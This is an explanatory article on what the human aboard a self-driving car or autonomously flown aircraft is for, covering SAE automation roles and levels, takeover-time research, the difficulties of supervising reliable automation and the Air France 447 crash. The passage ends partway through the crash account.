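# The human aboard a vehicle controlled by a highly capable autonomous system

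## What is the person aboard for when a machine drives or flies?

Many cars, aircraft and ships now have software that can steer them for long stretches without human help, but most still carry a person within reach of the controls. Manufacturers, regulators and armed forces assign that person's duties. Some people must watch the software constantly and correct its mistakes, some may do other things until the vehicle alerts them to take over, and some are only paying passengers. The recurring difficulty is that the software can act, and make mistakes, faster than a person can perceive.

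When a Tesla crosses a city using the company's Full Self-Driving function, it can pull away from the lights, change lane, slow for a cyclist and turn across oncoming traffic without the driver moving the wheel or a pedal. Officially, the driver is there to catch anything the software misses. The function still requires the driver's eyes on the road at all times, as TimesLIVE reported in *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026).

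### Five roles

Almost everyone who sits in such a vehicle has one of five roles.

| Role | What the person must watch | What the person can change | How soon they may have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual operator | The surroundings and the vehicle | Everything, from steering to destination | At once, throughout the trip |
| Supervisor | The surroundings and the software's behaviour | Can correct or switch off the software at any moment | At once, often with no warning |
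| Fallback user | Nothing continuously, but must notice alerts and obvious faults | Can take over, on request or by choice | Within seconds of an alert |
| Passenger | Nothing | The destination, and sometimes an early stop | Never |
| Safety pilot | The aircraft, its surroundings and the software under test | Can disengage the software and fly | At once |

The usual definitions for road vehicles come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association SAE International, commonly known as J3016. It defines supervising as monitoring the software, responding when it does something inappropriate, and completing whatever part of the driving it leaves undone. For example, if adaptive cruise control, which holds a gap to the car ahead, lets that gap shrink in a bend, the driver should notice and brake without being prompted.

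A fallback user has a lighter duty, at least on paper. SAE International asks this person only to be "receptive", in the way that someone can notice a phone ringing without having monitored it. The cue may be an alert from the software or an obvious fault in the vehicle. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls to the left, the fallback user should feel it and take the wheel, but they aren't expected to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror. They also don't have to watch for pedestrians the software might miss, since detecting people and objects is entirely the software's task at this level. When the software alerts the person to take over, it should keep driving for at least several seconds while they get ready.

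A passenger has no part in operating the vehicle, wherever they sit. If a car can handle a motorway journey alone, including its own breakdowns, the person behind the wheel is a driver on the slip road, a passenger on the motorway and a driver again at the exit.

A safety pilot is a qualified pilot aboard a test aircraft who lets experimental software fly and disengages it when it goes wrong. Safety pilots watch the system as a supervisor does, but they are trained professionals, and everyone aboard knows the software is unproven. Road testing has a similar role, the "in-vehicle fallback test driver". SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* gives guidance on training these drivers.

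All these labels describe what a design expects of the person, not what the person does. SAE International states that a driver who neglects the road is still the driver, and a fallback user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the fallback user. The convention makes sense for engineers, who have to know which tasks their system must perform and which it may leave to someone else, but it is not evidence that the person can perform the tasks left to them.

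### Levels 2, 3 and 4

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a person could drive). Each level applies to a function, and one car may offer functions at several levels. Most of the difficulty in saying what the person aboard is for arises at the three middle levels.

At Level 2, the software steers and sets the speed while the person supervises. The 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy*, published in September, has a plainer one-line descriptor for this level that calls for "continual driver supervision", though SAE warns that the descriptors are not the definitions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, despite its name, is a Level 2 function, and so is Ford's BlueCruise. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they must still watch the road, as TimesLIVE noted.

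At Level 3 the software does all of the driving within its operational design domain, and the person is a fallback user. The operational design domain is the set of conditions the manufacturer designed the system for, such as types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. It can be as narrow as one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A car can also reach the edge of its domain without leaving the road. SAE International gives the example of a motorway function that needs visible lane markings. If the markings are worn for a short stretch, the function relies on a digital map and the car in front. If they disappear for longer, it prompts the fallback user to take over.

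A current Level 3 car is hard to name. Mercedes-Benz has sold Drive Pilot, which worked in good weather on approved German motorways, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 95. But according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), observers expected Mercedes to drop it from its revised models during 2026, and BMW was discontinuing its equivalent in the 7 Series. A test car is a more reliable example for late 2026. Volkswagen's Chinese arm has begun Level 3 trials under a permit in the city of Hefei and plans customer deliveries for 2027, according to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026).

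Level 4 has no fallback user, so everyone aboard is a passenger. The software still works only within its domain, but when it fails or reaches the domain's boundary, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. Waymo's driverless taxis are the usual example of Level 4, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses them too.

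Levels 3 and 4 thus differ in who must deal with problems. Some Level 3 cars can pull over unaided where there is a clear shoulder, but they remain Level 3 because they may still need the person on a road without one. SAE rejects fractional levels for the same reason, since they would blur the division of labour that the levels are meant to mark. Carmakers in China nevertheless advertised "L2.9 smart driving" until regulators there issued mandatory standards in 2026, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. Drivers who bought these cars still had to supervise them.

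A car's level depends on what its manufacturer intended, so testing the car can't settle it. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises the whole drive from inside. To learn what the person in the seat has to do, one must therefore ask about the person as well as the level. J3016 covers only road vehicles, though its five roles apply fairly well to aircraft and ships, and better than its numbered levels do.

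### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and military writers also often describe a person's role in relation to a control loop, a repeating cycle of sensing the vehicle's state, comparing it with the state it should be in, and acting on the difference. A person is "in the loop" when the cycle cannot run without them, as with a manual operator or a weapons officer who must approve each shot. A person is "on the loop" when the machine runs the cycle alone while they watch and can step in, as a supervisor or safety pilot does.

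"Out of the loop" has two easily confused meanings. In arguments about weapons, it usually describes a design in which the machine selects and acts without any person able to intervene. Psychologists who study automation use it to describe a person who no longer follows what the machine is doing well enough to correct it. The psychological meaning is more useful aboard a vehicle because it identifies a failure that the design does not show. A supervisor with a working brake pedal and full legal authority is on the loop by design, but is out of the loop in the psychological sense if their mind has been elsewhere for two minutes. With a fallback user, the designers accept this state from the start and rely on the person to start following the situation again when the alert sounds.

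### Four things that manual driving joins

In a car without automation, the person who turns the wheel also decides when to turn it, sees why, and answers for the result. People call all of this "control". SAE International strongly discourages the word because its legal, technical and popular meanings differ, and because saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that all human authority is lost. The word covers at least moment-to-moment control, authority to overrule, knowledge of the situation, and responsibility for the result. Automation can give each of these to a different holder.

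An experiment at Delft University of Technology shows how far moment-to-moment control and authority can be separated. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator on a two-way country road. The speed stayed at 50 km/h, and the drivers controlled only the steering. In each automated run the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning (a silent failure), and only the driver could prevent the crash. The researchers tested two ways of dividing the steering. In traded control, a push on the wheel above a small threshold (0.2 newton-metres) cut the software's authority to zero, and the software regained it gradually once the driver had eased off for more than a second. In haptic shared control, driver and software both applied force to the wheel throughout, so the driver could feel which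 way the software was steering and had to work with or against it.

The driver had the same duty in both modes but a different kind of power. Drivers reported a weaker sense of control when the wheel resisted them or when the car was set to do something they did not intend, and a stronger one when gentle guidance matched what they meant to do. The sample was small, young and drawn from one university, and the paper presents the results as preliminary evidence for its method of measurement. Because the drivers had heard beforehand that the system might cause collisions, the study bears on how an override feels to someone who is ready to use it, but it cannot show how often an unprepared driver would use it.

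A driver can have the authority to intervene without knowing that it is necessary. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating crashes of Teslas in sun glare, fog and airborne dust with Full Self-Driving engaged. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the regulator found that the system did not detect the poor visibility and failed to alert drivers until just before impact. In several cases it had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Those drivers could have braked at any moment and could presumably see the fog, but they had no way to tell that the software was not tracking the car in front.

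The person may remain responsible even after the system has taken over much of their other work. In October 2025, a Changan car in assisted-driving mode hit a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi, China, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the car had failed to detect the trailer. City News Service reports that the official investigation blamed the crash primarily on the driver's distraction and over-reliance on the system. At Level 3 and above, liability shifts towards the manufacturer, though how far depends on national law. SAE J3016 does not settle liability because it assigns only technical roles.

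George and colleagues compare a car driver, who has much control and much responsibility, with a train passenger, who has little of either. In both cases, responsibility matches control. A Waymo passenger is in much the same position as the train passenger. A Level 2 driver, however, keeps nearly all the responsibility of a conventional driver while doing much less of the driving. Proposals for "meaningful human control", the requirement that people keep enough control over an autonomous system to be responsible for what it does, start from this mismatch.

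### Three time scales

How much a person can do also depends on how quickly it has to happen. SAE divides driving into three kinds of effort, following a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon. Operational effort means keeping the vehicle stable and on its path, through steering and braking corrections that take fractions of a second. Tactical effort means deciding on manoeuvres within seconds, such as whether to overtake or how fast to enter a bend. Strategic effort means deciding whether to travel, where to and by what route, and usually allows minutes or more. A pilot who levels the wings in a gust, turns away from a storm cell and later picks another airport has made all three kinds of effort. These timescales are longer on a large ship, where a single change of course may take minutes to complete.

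Automation has taken over driving starting with the fastest tasks. SAE International describes driving as nested loops, with the operational loop innermost. Level 2 software takes over the operational loop, and Levels 3 to 5 take over the tactical loop as well. The strategic loop falls outside SAE's definition of the driving task. A Level 2 supervisor must therefore catch the software's errors in the fastest part of driving, where machines have the greatest advantage over human reflexes. A person usually needs seconds to notice a wrong steering movement, understand it and reach for the wheel.

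Decisions about route and destination give the person more time, but not always more control. In a driverless taxi, the passenger chooses the destination and software chooses the route. The operator of a driverless taxi fleet may also automate the timing of trips and even the choice of destination. The person's right to interrupt depends on the level of automation. A Level 3 car should hand over the driving whenever the fallback user asks. A Level 4 car with controls for a driver may delay the handover, for example until it has left a convoy whose gaps are too small for a human driver. A Level 4 car without such controls may offer only a lever that requests a stop.

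So whether the person aboard is "in control" has no single answer, even for one person on one trip. The answer can differ for moment-to-moment control, authority, knowledge and responsibility, and for each of these it can differ by time scale. In each case, the question is whether the person can still exercise it or holds it only because a manual, a statute or a military doctrine assigns it to them.

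## Can a person react in time to correct the machine?

Suppose a supervised car on a motorway starts steering towards a lorry in the next lane. To prevent a collision, the supervisor has to notice the movement, recognise that the car is making an error and not avoiding debris, decide whether to steer or brake, and move their hands or feet, all before the car reaches the lorry.

### From noticing to moving

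In laboratory tests where people only have to press a button when a light comes on, they typically take about a quarter of a second. Drivers of ordinary cars typically take 1 to 1.5 seconds to brake for an unexpected hazard, because they also have to recognise the hazard, decide to brake and move a foot from one pedal to the other.

Someone taking over from automation may also have to look back at the road and return to a driving position. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites two experiments that show how widely takeover times can vary. In one, drivers braked on average 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, a signal that needed no interpretation. In the other, drivers were given a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry, and they took over on average 19.8 seconds after it started. When automation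 fails silently, without any warning, times tend to be nearer the low end. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) reports that drivers in earlier laboratory studies responded within roughly one to two seconds when the need to steer was obvious.

Researchers struggle to time understanding and deciding separately because neither produces a visible movement. They can record when a driver's eyes return to the road and when the hands reach the wheel, but they must infer the rest. Movement can take up a large share of the total reaction time. In another experiment, Zhang and some of her colleagues found that drivers took longer to bring their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the alert, especially when their arms had far to move.

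The supervisor has to keep up with the vehicle's movement, which is much slower than the processor. A driving or flight computer typically runs its control loop ten to a hundred times a second, so it completes between nine and ninety cycles while a driver is braking for a stop sign. That comparison exaggerates the human disadvantage, because software may need several cycles to identify an object, and a two-tonne car can't change course as fast as a computer can change its command.

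### Takeover times in 129 experiments

Zhang and colleagues collected every suitable experiment they could find up to December 2018 in which a person took over from Level 2 or higher automation after a request or a critical event. They found 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 different sets of driving conditions. They defined takeover time as the time from the request or event to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. They compared conditions within the same experiment, looked for correlations across experiments, and then combined both kinds of evidence in a statistical model.

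The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures the spread among the 520 averages, not how much individual drivers differ.

The comparisons within experiments are the best guide to what causes a fast or slow takeover, because they change one condition and hold the others constant. The larger effects were these:

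| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower | Six or more |
| Handheld device in use | 1.33 s slower | Six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster | Six or more |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s slower | Five or fewer |
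| Request by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | 1.41 s faster | Five or fewer |

The time budget runs from the start of the request or event until the car reaches the obstacle or the limit of its automation. Drivers used more time when they had more. They took over in an average of 2.25 seconds in the most urgent scenarios, which mostly left eight seconds or less before a collision, and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to motivation. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking the wheel. The overall average of 2.72 seconds therefore partly reflects how hurried the drivers were and should not be taken for a biological limit.

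Holding a phone or tablet slowed drivers' reactions in all three analyses, but by different amounts. The combined model estimates a delay of about 0.56 seconds in a typical urgent scenario, less than half the delay found in the direct comparisons. Even the shorter delay matters when a car has only a second or two before impact.

The averages probably make people look faster than they would be in a real first emergency, because most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, and drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. The studies also left drivers who never responded out of their averages. Almost all the data also came from simulators. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, count only three studies on public roads and two on test tracks.

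The limited evidence from real cars suggests faster responses, but it comes from unusual drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites 1,143 takeovers by test drivers at four manufacturers. Average response time ranged from 0.83 seconds at one manufacturer to 3.10 at another. Watching for faults is a test driver's job, so these figures show how quickly a prepared person can respond but are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter would.

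Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis have since pooled 51 studies of Levels 2 and 3, according to NRSO, the road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens. Their results partly conflict with the earlier ones. In *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, Sekadakis gives an equation in which each extra second of time budget adds 0.11 seconds to the mean takeover time. Zhang and colleagues also found that people take over more slowly when they have more time. But an urgent scenario adds 2.3 seconds in Sekadakis's equation, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency makes people faster.

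The earlier work is more convincing on urgency because it includes experiments that varied only the time budget. An equation fitted across many studies can reflect other differences between them, and Sekadakis himself notes that the studies define takeover inconsistently and often omit any measure of variability.

### Acting before understanding

Takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first input, which may be very small. Liang and colleagues note that researchers generally count a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Some studies stop measuring even earlier, when a hand touches the wheel. A driver can do any of these things without knowing what is on the road ahead.

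A person can respond to a warning beep before knowing what caused it. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers get their hands and feet ready in about the same time whatever the traffic situation, which suggests that this preparation is largely reflexive. Understanding comes later and depends on the situation. In one experiment they describe, drivers with seven seconds to take over still understood their surroundings poorly. Mole and colleagues add that when the automation fails without warning, drivers may take considerably longer to steady their steering than to start steering.

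A driver can take over quickly but control the vehicle poorly. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This doesn't prove that haste caused the crashes, because dangerous situations lead to both quick responses and collisions.

An experiment in Sekadakis's dissertation gives better evidence, because it changed the car's interface. When the interface used sights, sounds and vibration to explain what was happening, drivers recognised the takeover request sooner but took longer to take control, and they had fewer near-collisions. They apparently spent the extra time working out what to do.

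### Slow drivers

Designers can learn little about safety from an average takeover time, because the drivers who crash are usually among the slow ones. Takeover times are right-skewed, with most people responding fairly quickly and a few taking much longer. Claims Journal (2017) reported that when Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers to take over with no emergency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The researchers advised designers to accommodate that whole range. Visual Expert, a human-factors website, reports the same skew in ordinary driving and argues that a safe time budget must exceed the commonly recommended seven seconds to allow for this variability.

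Some drivers may react too late even when the average driver reacts in time. In one experiment tabulated by Liang and colleagues, young drivers in dense traffic had seven seconds to avoid an obstacle and took 3.52 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.17. If the individual times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for right-skewed data, a rough calculation suggests that about one driver in ninety, or some 11,000 in a million, would not have touched the controls within the seven seconds.

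Selecting fast drivers would only partly solve the problem, because a driver who responds promptly on one occasion may be slow on the next. In Mole and colleagues' predictions, differences between one person's own attempts accounted for about 61% of the variation, and differences between people for 35%. The sample was small, so the exact split may not hold elsewhere.

Designers can allow for slow drivers by issuing the takeover request earlier. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the ten that also reported takeover time, measured up to the driver's first input, it averaged 2.65 seconds. The recommended budget left drivers another 6 seconds, more than two thirds of the total. They need this time, which Liang and colleagues call the takeover buffer, to finish assessing the scene, complete the manoeuvre and steady the car.

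More time isn't always better, though. A driver who sees no danger may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* and found that drivers take over later when the first alert comes earlier. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car should predict how long its current driver will need and time the request accordingly. This proposal, like the transition periods that regulators require, helps only when the software detects that it needs help. In a silent failure, the time the person gets depends on how the vehicle is moving and how close it is to anything it could hit.

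### The timing condition

For a correction to be useful, the following must hold:

noticing + understanding + deciding + moving ≤ time available

The time available to correct the machine runs from the first perceivable sign of the error to the last moment when an input could still prevent harm. In practice, the steps in a person's response overlap, and a startled driver may act without understanding the error at all. That makes the response faster, but whether it is right then depends on habit and luck.

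The car and the lorry can now be given numbers. Suppose the software makes the car veer sideways with a constant acceleration of 3 m/s², a little under a third of the acceleration of gravity, and the gap to the lorry is 0.9 metres. A car that starts with no sideways speed crosses a gap *d* at acceleration *a* in a time

*t* = √(2*d*/*a*) = √(2 × 0.9 / 3) ≈ 0.77 seconds.

The driver has less than 0.77 seconds to react, because by then the car is moving sideways at 2.3 metres per second and the driver has to stop that movement before the two vehicles touch. If the driver can push the car back as hard as the software pushed it out, stopping takes up half the gap, so the correction must take effect within about 0.55 seconds. Drivers who only had to brake for a red stop sign needed 0.87 seconds, so a supervisor with their hands in their lap will almost certainly be too late. A driver already gripping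 the wheel might resist the turn almost at once, but Zhang and colleagues left out experiments that required a hand on the wheel, so their averages don't cover that case.

Aircraft are usually much further apart than cars, but they move much faster. The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter flown by experimental software, with safety pilots aboard. It came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour, according to PC Gamer's *An AI-controlled F16 has performed its first ever dogfight*. If the gap had been closing at that speed, the aircraft would have met in about 1.1 seconds.

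PC Gamer, however, gives 1,200 miles per hour as the jets' speed and does not call it a closing speed, the rate at which the distance between them shrank. At that speed, two jets flying side by side would have a closing speed near zero, while two flying head-on would close at 2,400 miles per hour and meet in under 0.6 seconds. The 1.1 seconds is therefore an illustration and does not describe what the safety pilots faced. According to the Air Force, they never had to use their safety systems in the dogfight tests.

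The illustration is still useful because a pilot would also have less than the full 1.1 seconds to react. Even if the aircraft could pull seven times the force of gravity instantly, it would need about half a second to move 10 metres out of the way. That leaves roughly 0.6 seconds to notice, understand, decide and move the stick, about the same time as the driver had beside the lorry.

### Errors that leave enough time

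Many machine errors develop far more slowly than these. If the car beside the lorry drifted with an acceleration of 0.1 m/s², it would take about 4.2 seconds to cross the same gap, and a driver who was watching could usually steer back in time. But milder errors are harder to notice, so people lose some of the extra time.

Mole and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulator. Drivers supervised a car on a bend, and in each 15-second trial the software started to turn slightly too much or too little, without warning. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. For each extra second they had before the car would leave the lane, they waited about 0.64 seconds longer and kept the other 0.36 as a safety margin. The researchers' fitted line puts the average response at about 2.7 seconds when the fault allowed 4.7 seconds, leaving 2 seconds to spare. Drivers left the road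 in nine trials, or 0.25% of the total.

That is an impressive record, but the drivers had little else to do and a fault occurred in every trial. When they also had to listen for certain letters, they responded about a tenth of a second later and steered back less firmly. The researchers' model, which allows for variation within and between drivers, predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes from plausible failures. On the road, a supervisor may go months without a serious fault, and attention declines long before one occurs.

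Other errors are failures to act, as when a car doesn't brake for a stationary lorry. Suppose the car is travelling at 120 km/h and would normally begin braking gently, at 3 m/s², about 185 metres before the lorry. A driver who brakes hard, at 8 m/s², can still stop if they begin 69 metres away. The car covers the distance between those points in about 3.5 seconds. An attentive driver with average reactions could notice that the car hadn't started braking and stop it before the lorry, but a slower driver, or one who waited a little longer to see what the car would do, would hit the lorry.

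People can also avoid having to react quickly by acting before anything goes wrong. Soares and colleagues distinguish known limits of a system, such as difficulty with faded lane markings, from malfunctions that its designers did not foresee. A driver who knows about a limit can see worn markings or roadworks ahead and take over early. The Tesla drivers in fog, whose cars alerted them only just before impact, could in principle have taken over when they entered the fog. Experiments on takeover time tend not to measure this ability. Zhang and colleagues excluded studies that presented an obstacle and a request to take over at different moments, because nobody could tell which had prompted the response. In one of these studies, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the request.

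A person watching the road therefore has a good chance of correcting errors that build up over several seconds, and of handling system limits that they know about and can see coming. If an error leaves between one and four seconds, the outcome depends on who is driving, what they are holding and how quickly they respond that day. No supervisor can reliably correct a hard swerve beside another vehicle, or an error that shows no outward sign until impact is unavoidable. Keeping more distance helps only a little, since doubling the gap to the lorry raises the crossing time from 0.77 to 1.1 seconds. The car has to block such a swerve itself, for example with separately tested software that rejects steering commands outside set bounds.

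## Why do people supervise a reliable machine badly?

A supervisor on a real road waits far longer for a serious fault than the drivers in Mole and colleagues' simulator did. Psychologists studied this kind of waiting in factories and cockpits long before cars could steer themselves, and many came to doubt that people can do it well.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the best-known statement of the problem, though it is mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge wrote that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator is left with the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

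Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. A former expert who has spent years watching may perform like a novice when they take over. Operators usually take over after something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. If the plant behaves oddly, they can't easily tell whether the cause is the original fault or their own clumsy correction.

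Knowledge fades in the same way, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. In manual plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over at once has no time to do so.

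Bainbridge cited experiments from the 1940s and 1950s showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

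Bainbridge's most basic objection is that if engineers install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and they may lack the knowledge even for that. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need help, may require the most spending on operator training.

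Bainbridge's paper draws on earlier research and reports no experiment of its own. A motorway also changes more than a control panel does, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly to driving. But for failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. In a Level 2 car, the driver has to handle many failures that unfold this quickly.

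### Five ways to fail at supervision

People often put all of this down to "inattention", but it covers at least five problems with different remedies.

The first reason is a decline in vigilance, meaning that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) links this decline to underload, or having too little to do. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), people monitored a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and had to respond when another vehicle had stopped dangerously at a junction. As the drive went on, they missed more hazards and took longer to respond to the rest.

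Complacency is checking less because the machine has earned trust. Even a rested driver can be complacent in the first minute of a trip, because complacency doesn't depend on tiredness. It is partly reasonable, since checking takes effort and almost never reveals a problem. A Tesla owner interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and shut the function off.

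A driver can also lose situation awareness, which Mica Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, defined as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A driver may see a lorry's brake lights but not realise that their own car isn't slowing. Handing over the steering may contribute to this loss. When people steer, their eyes guide their hands, and *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving under daytime and after dark lighting conditions* describes how automation breaks that link. In an experiment the paper cites, Navarro and colleagues found that drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead and then drove less steadily after taking over.

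Mode confusion means being wrong about what the automation is doing. In *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study of level-2 automated vehicle technology*, Wilson, Yang and colleagues (2020) observed drivers who believed the car was driving itself when it was not. Attention reminders can also cause this error. Another Tesla owner in the disengagement interviews found it hard to get the car to detect their hands on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

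Loss of skill is the slowest of the five causes to develop and the one Bainbridge stressed most. For now it probably matters more for airline pilots than for car drivers, most of whom still steer by hand every day.

### One rescue in eight years

Better automation can make several of these problems worse. Suppose a driver covers 12,000 miles a year with a system that needs the driver to intervene once in 100,000 miles on average. That is about once every eight years (100,000 ÷ 12,000 ≈ 8.3). If these cases occur at random, about 55% of such drivers (e^(−0.6)) would go five years without being needed, and each uneventful year would give them another reason to stop watching.

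A fleet with a million such drivers would need them to make 120,000 rescues a year. The number of crashes depends on the share they miss. This table uses invented shares to show how the two quantities interact.

| How often the system needs rescue | Rescues needed per year | Share missed | Failed rescues per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 miles | 120,000 | 5% | 6,000 |
| Once in 200,000 miles | 60,000 | 15% | 9,000 |
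| Once in 1,000,000 miles | 12,000 | 30% | 3,600 |

In the second row, the system is twice as good as in the first, but more rescues fail because drivers have relaxed faster than the software has improved. Drivers supervise worst in the third row, yet the fewest rescues fail there, so worse supervision does not always mean more crashes. The risky stage is in between, when a system works well enough that people stop watching it but still fails often enough to need supervision.

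### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars tested whether drivers would act in time if they were kept looking at the road. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for 30 minutes behind another vehicle. That vehicle then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the driver had to intervene.

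In one study, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit an object while looking straight at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits didn't prevent this either. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not realise they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

The study had only 76 drivers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. People on a manufacturer's test track may also assume that nobody would let them get hurt, and some may have thought a rubbish bag wasn't worth braking for. But most measures of attention treat looking and understanding as the same thing, and this result separates them.

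In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) studied how supervision changes with repeated use. They put 45 people in a simulator at the Technical University of Munich for five 25-minute city drives over 9 to 13 days. The drivers were asked to imagine going home after a busy day, and they had a tablet and a phone holder within reach. In one study, the software handled ordinary traffic without trouble. In the other, it sometimes reached a limit, sounded an alert and switched off four seconds later. Both groups also experienced silent failures, in which the display still showed the system as active.

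Drivers who had met the announced limits trusted the system more realistically, kept up their monitoring better and intervened better. The researchers nevertheless called the number of critical responses to the silent failures "alarming", though the car had an up-to-date gaze monitor. The tablet and the relaxed scenario invited distraction, and nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so the experiment may exaggerate how often real drivers fail. This affects the comparison between the two groups less, since both drove under the same conditions. The comparison suggests that people supervise better when they occasionally see what a machine can't do. Bainbridge warned, however, against adding artificial failures, because operators would stop trusting the system.

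Real drivers often intervene. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Most drivers used the factory-fitted system. Wang and Zhou reviewed video and vehicle data and kept 6,206 events in which the driver was following a lane or another car, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights. When the takeover involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation disengaged in 65.6% of cases. This means these drivers were mostly correcting the car on their own initiative, as supervisors should.

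The danger often increased briefly after drivers took over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 events in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision (the time until the vehicles would touch at their current speeds) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, time to collision reached its minimum an average of about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A supervisor who steps in as the gap is running out therefore needs time for the braking to take effect as well as time to reach the pedal.

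Wang and Zhou also compared the automated approach with a model of how drivers brake by hand. Disengagement was more likely when the gap was closing faster, relative to the distance left, than the modelled driver would have allowed. This suggests that people notice when the car brakes later than they would. But each recording centres on a takeover, so we can't tell from them how often a driver should have acted but didn't.

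### Air France 447

Official crash investigations describe those missed cases in detail. They also show that attention is not always the main problem.

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 02:02, and two co-pilots remained at the controls. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's air-accident investigator, ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05, with a warning.

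The aircraft was cruising level at 35,000 feet and would have stayed near that altitude if the crew had held roughly the same pitch and thrust. But the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet while losing speed. From 02:10:51 a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The captain came back at about 02:11:42, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, killing everyone aboard.

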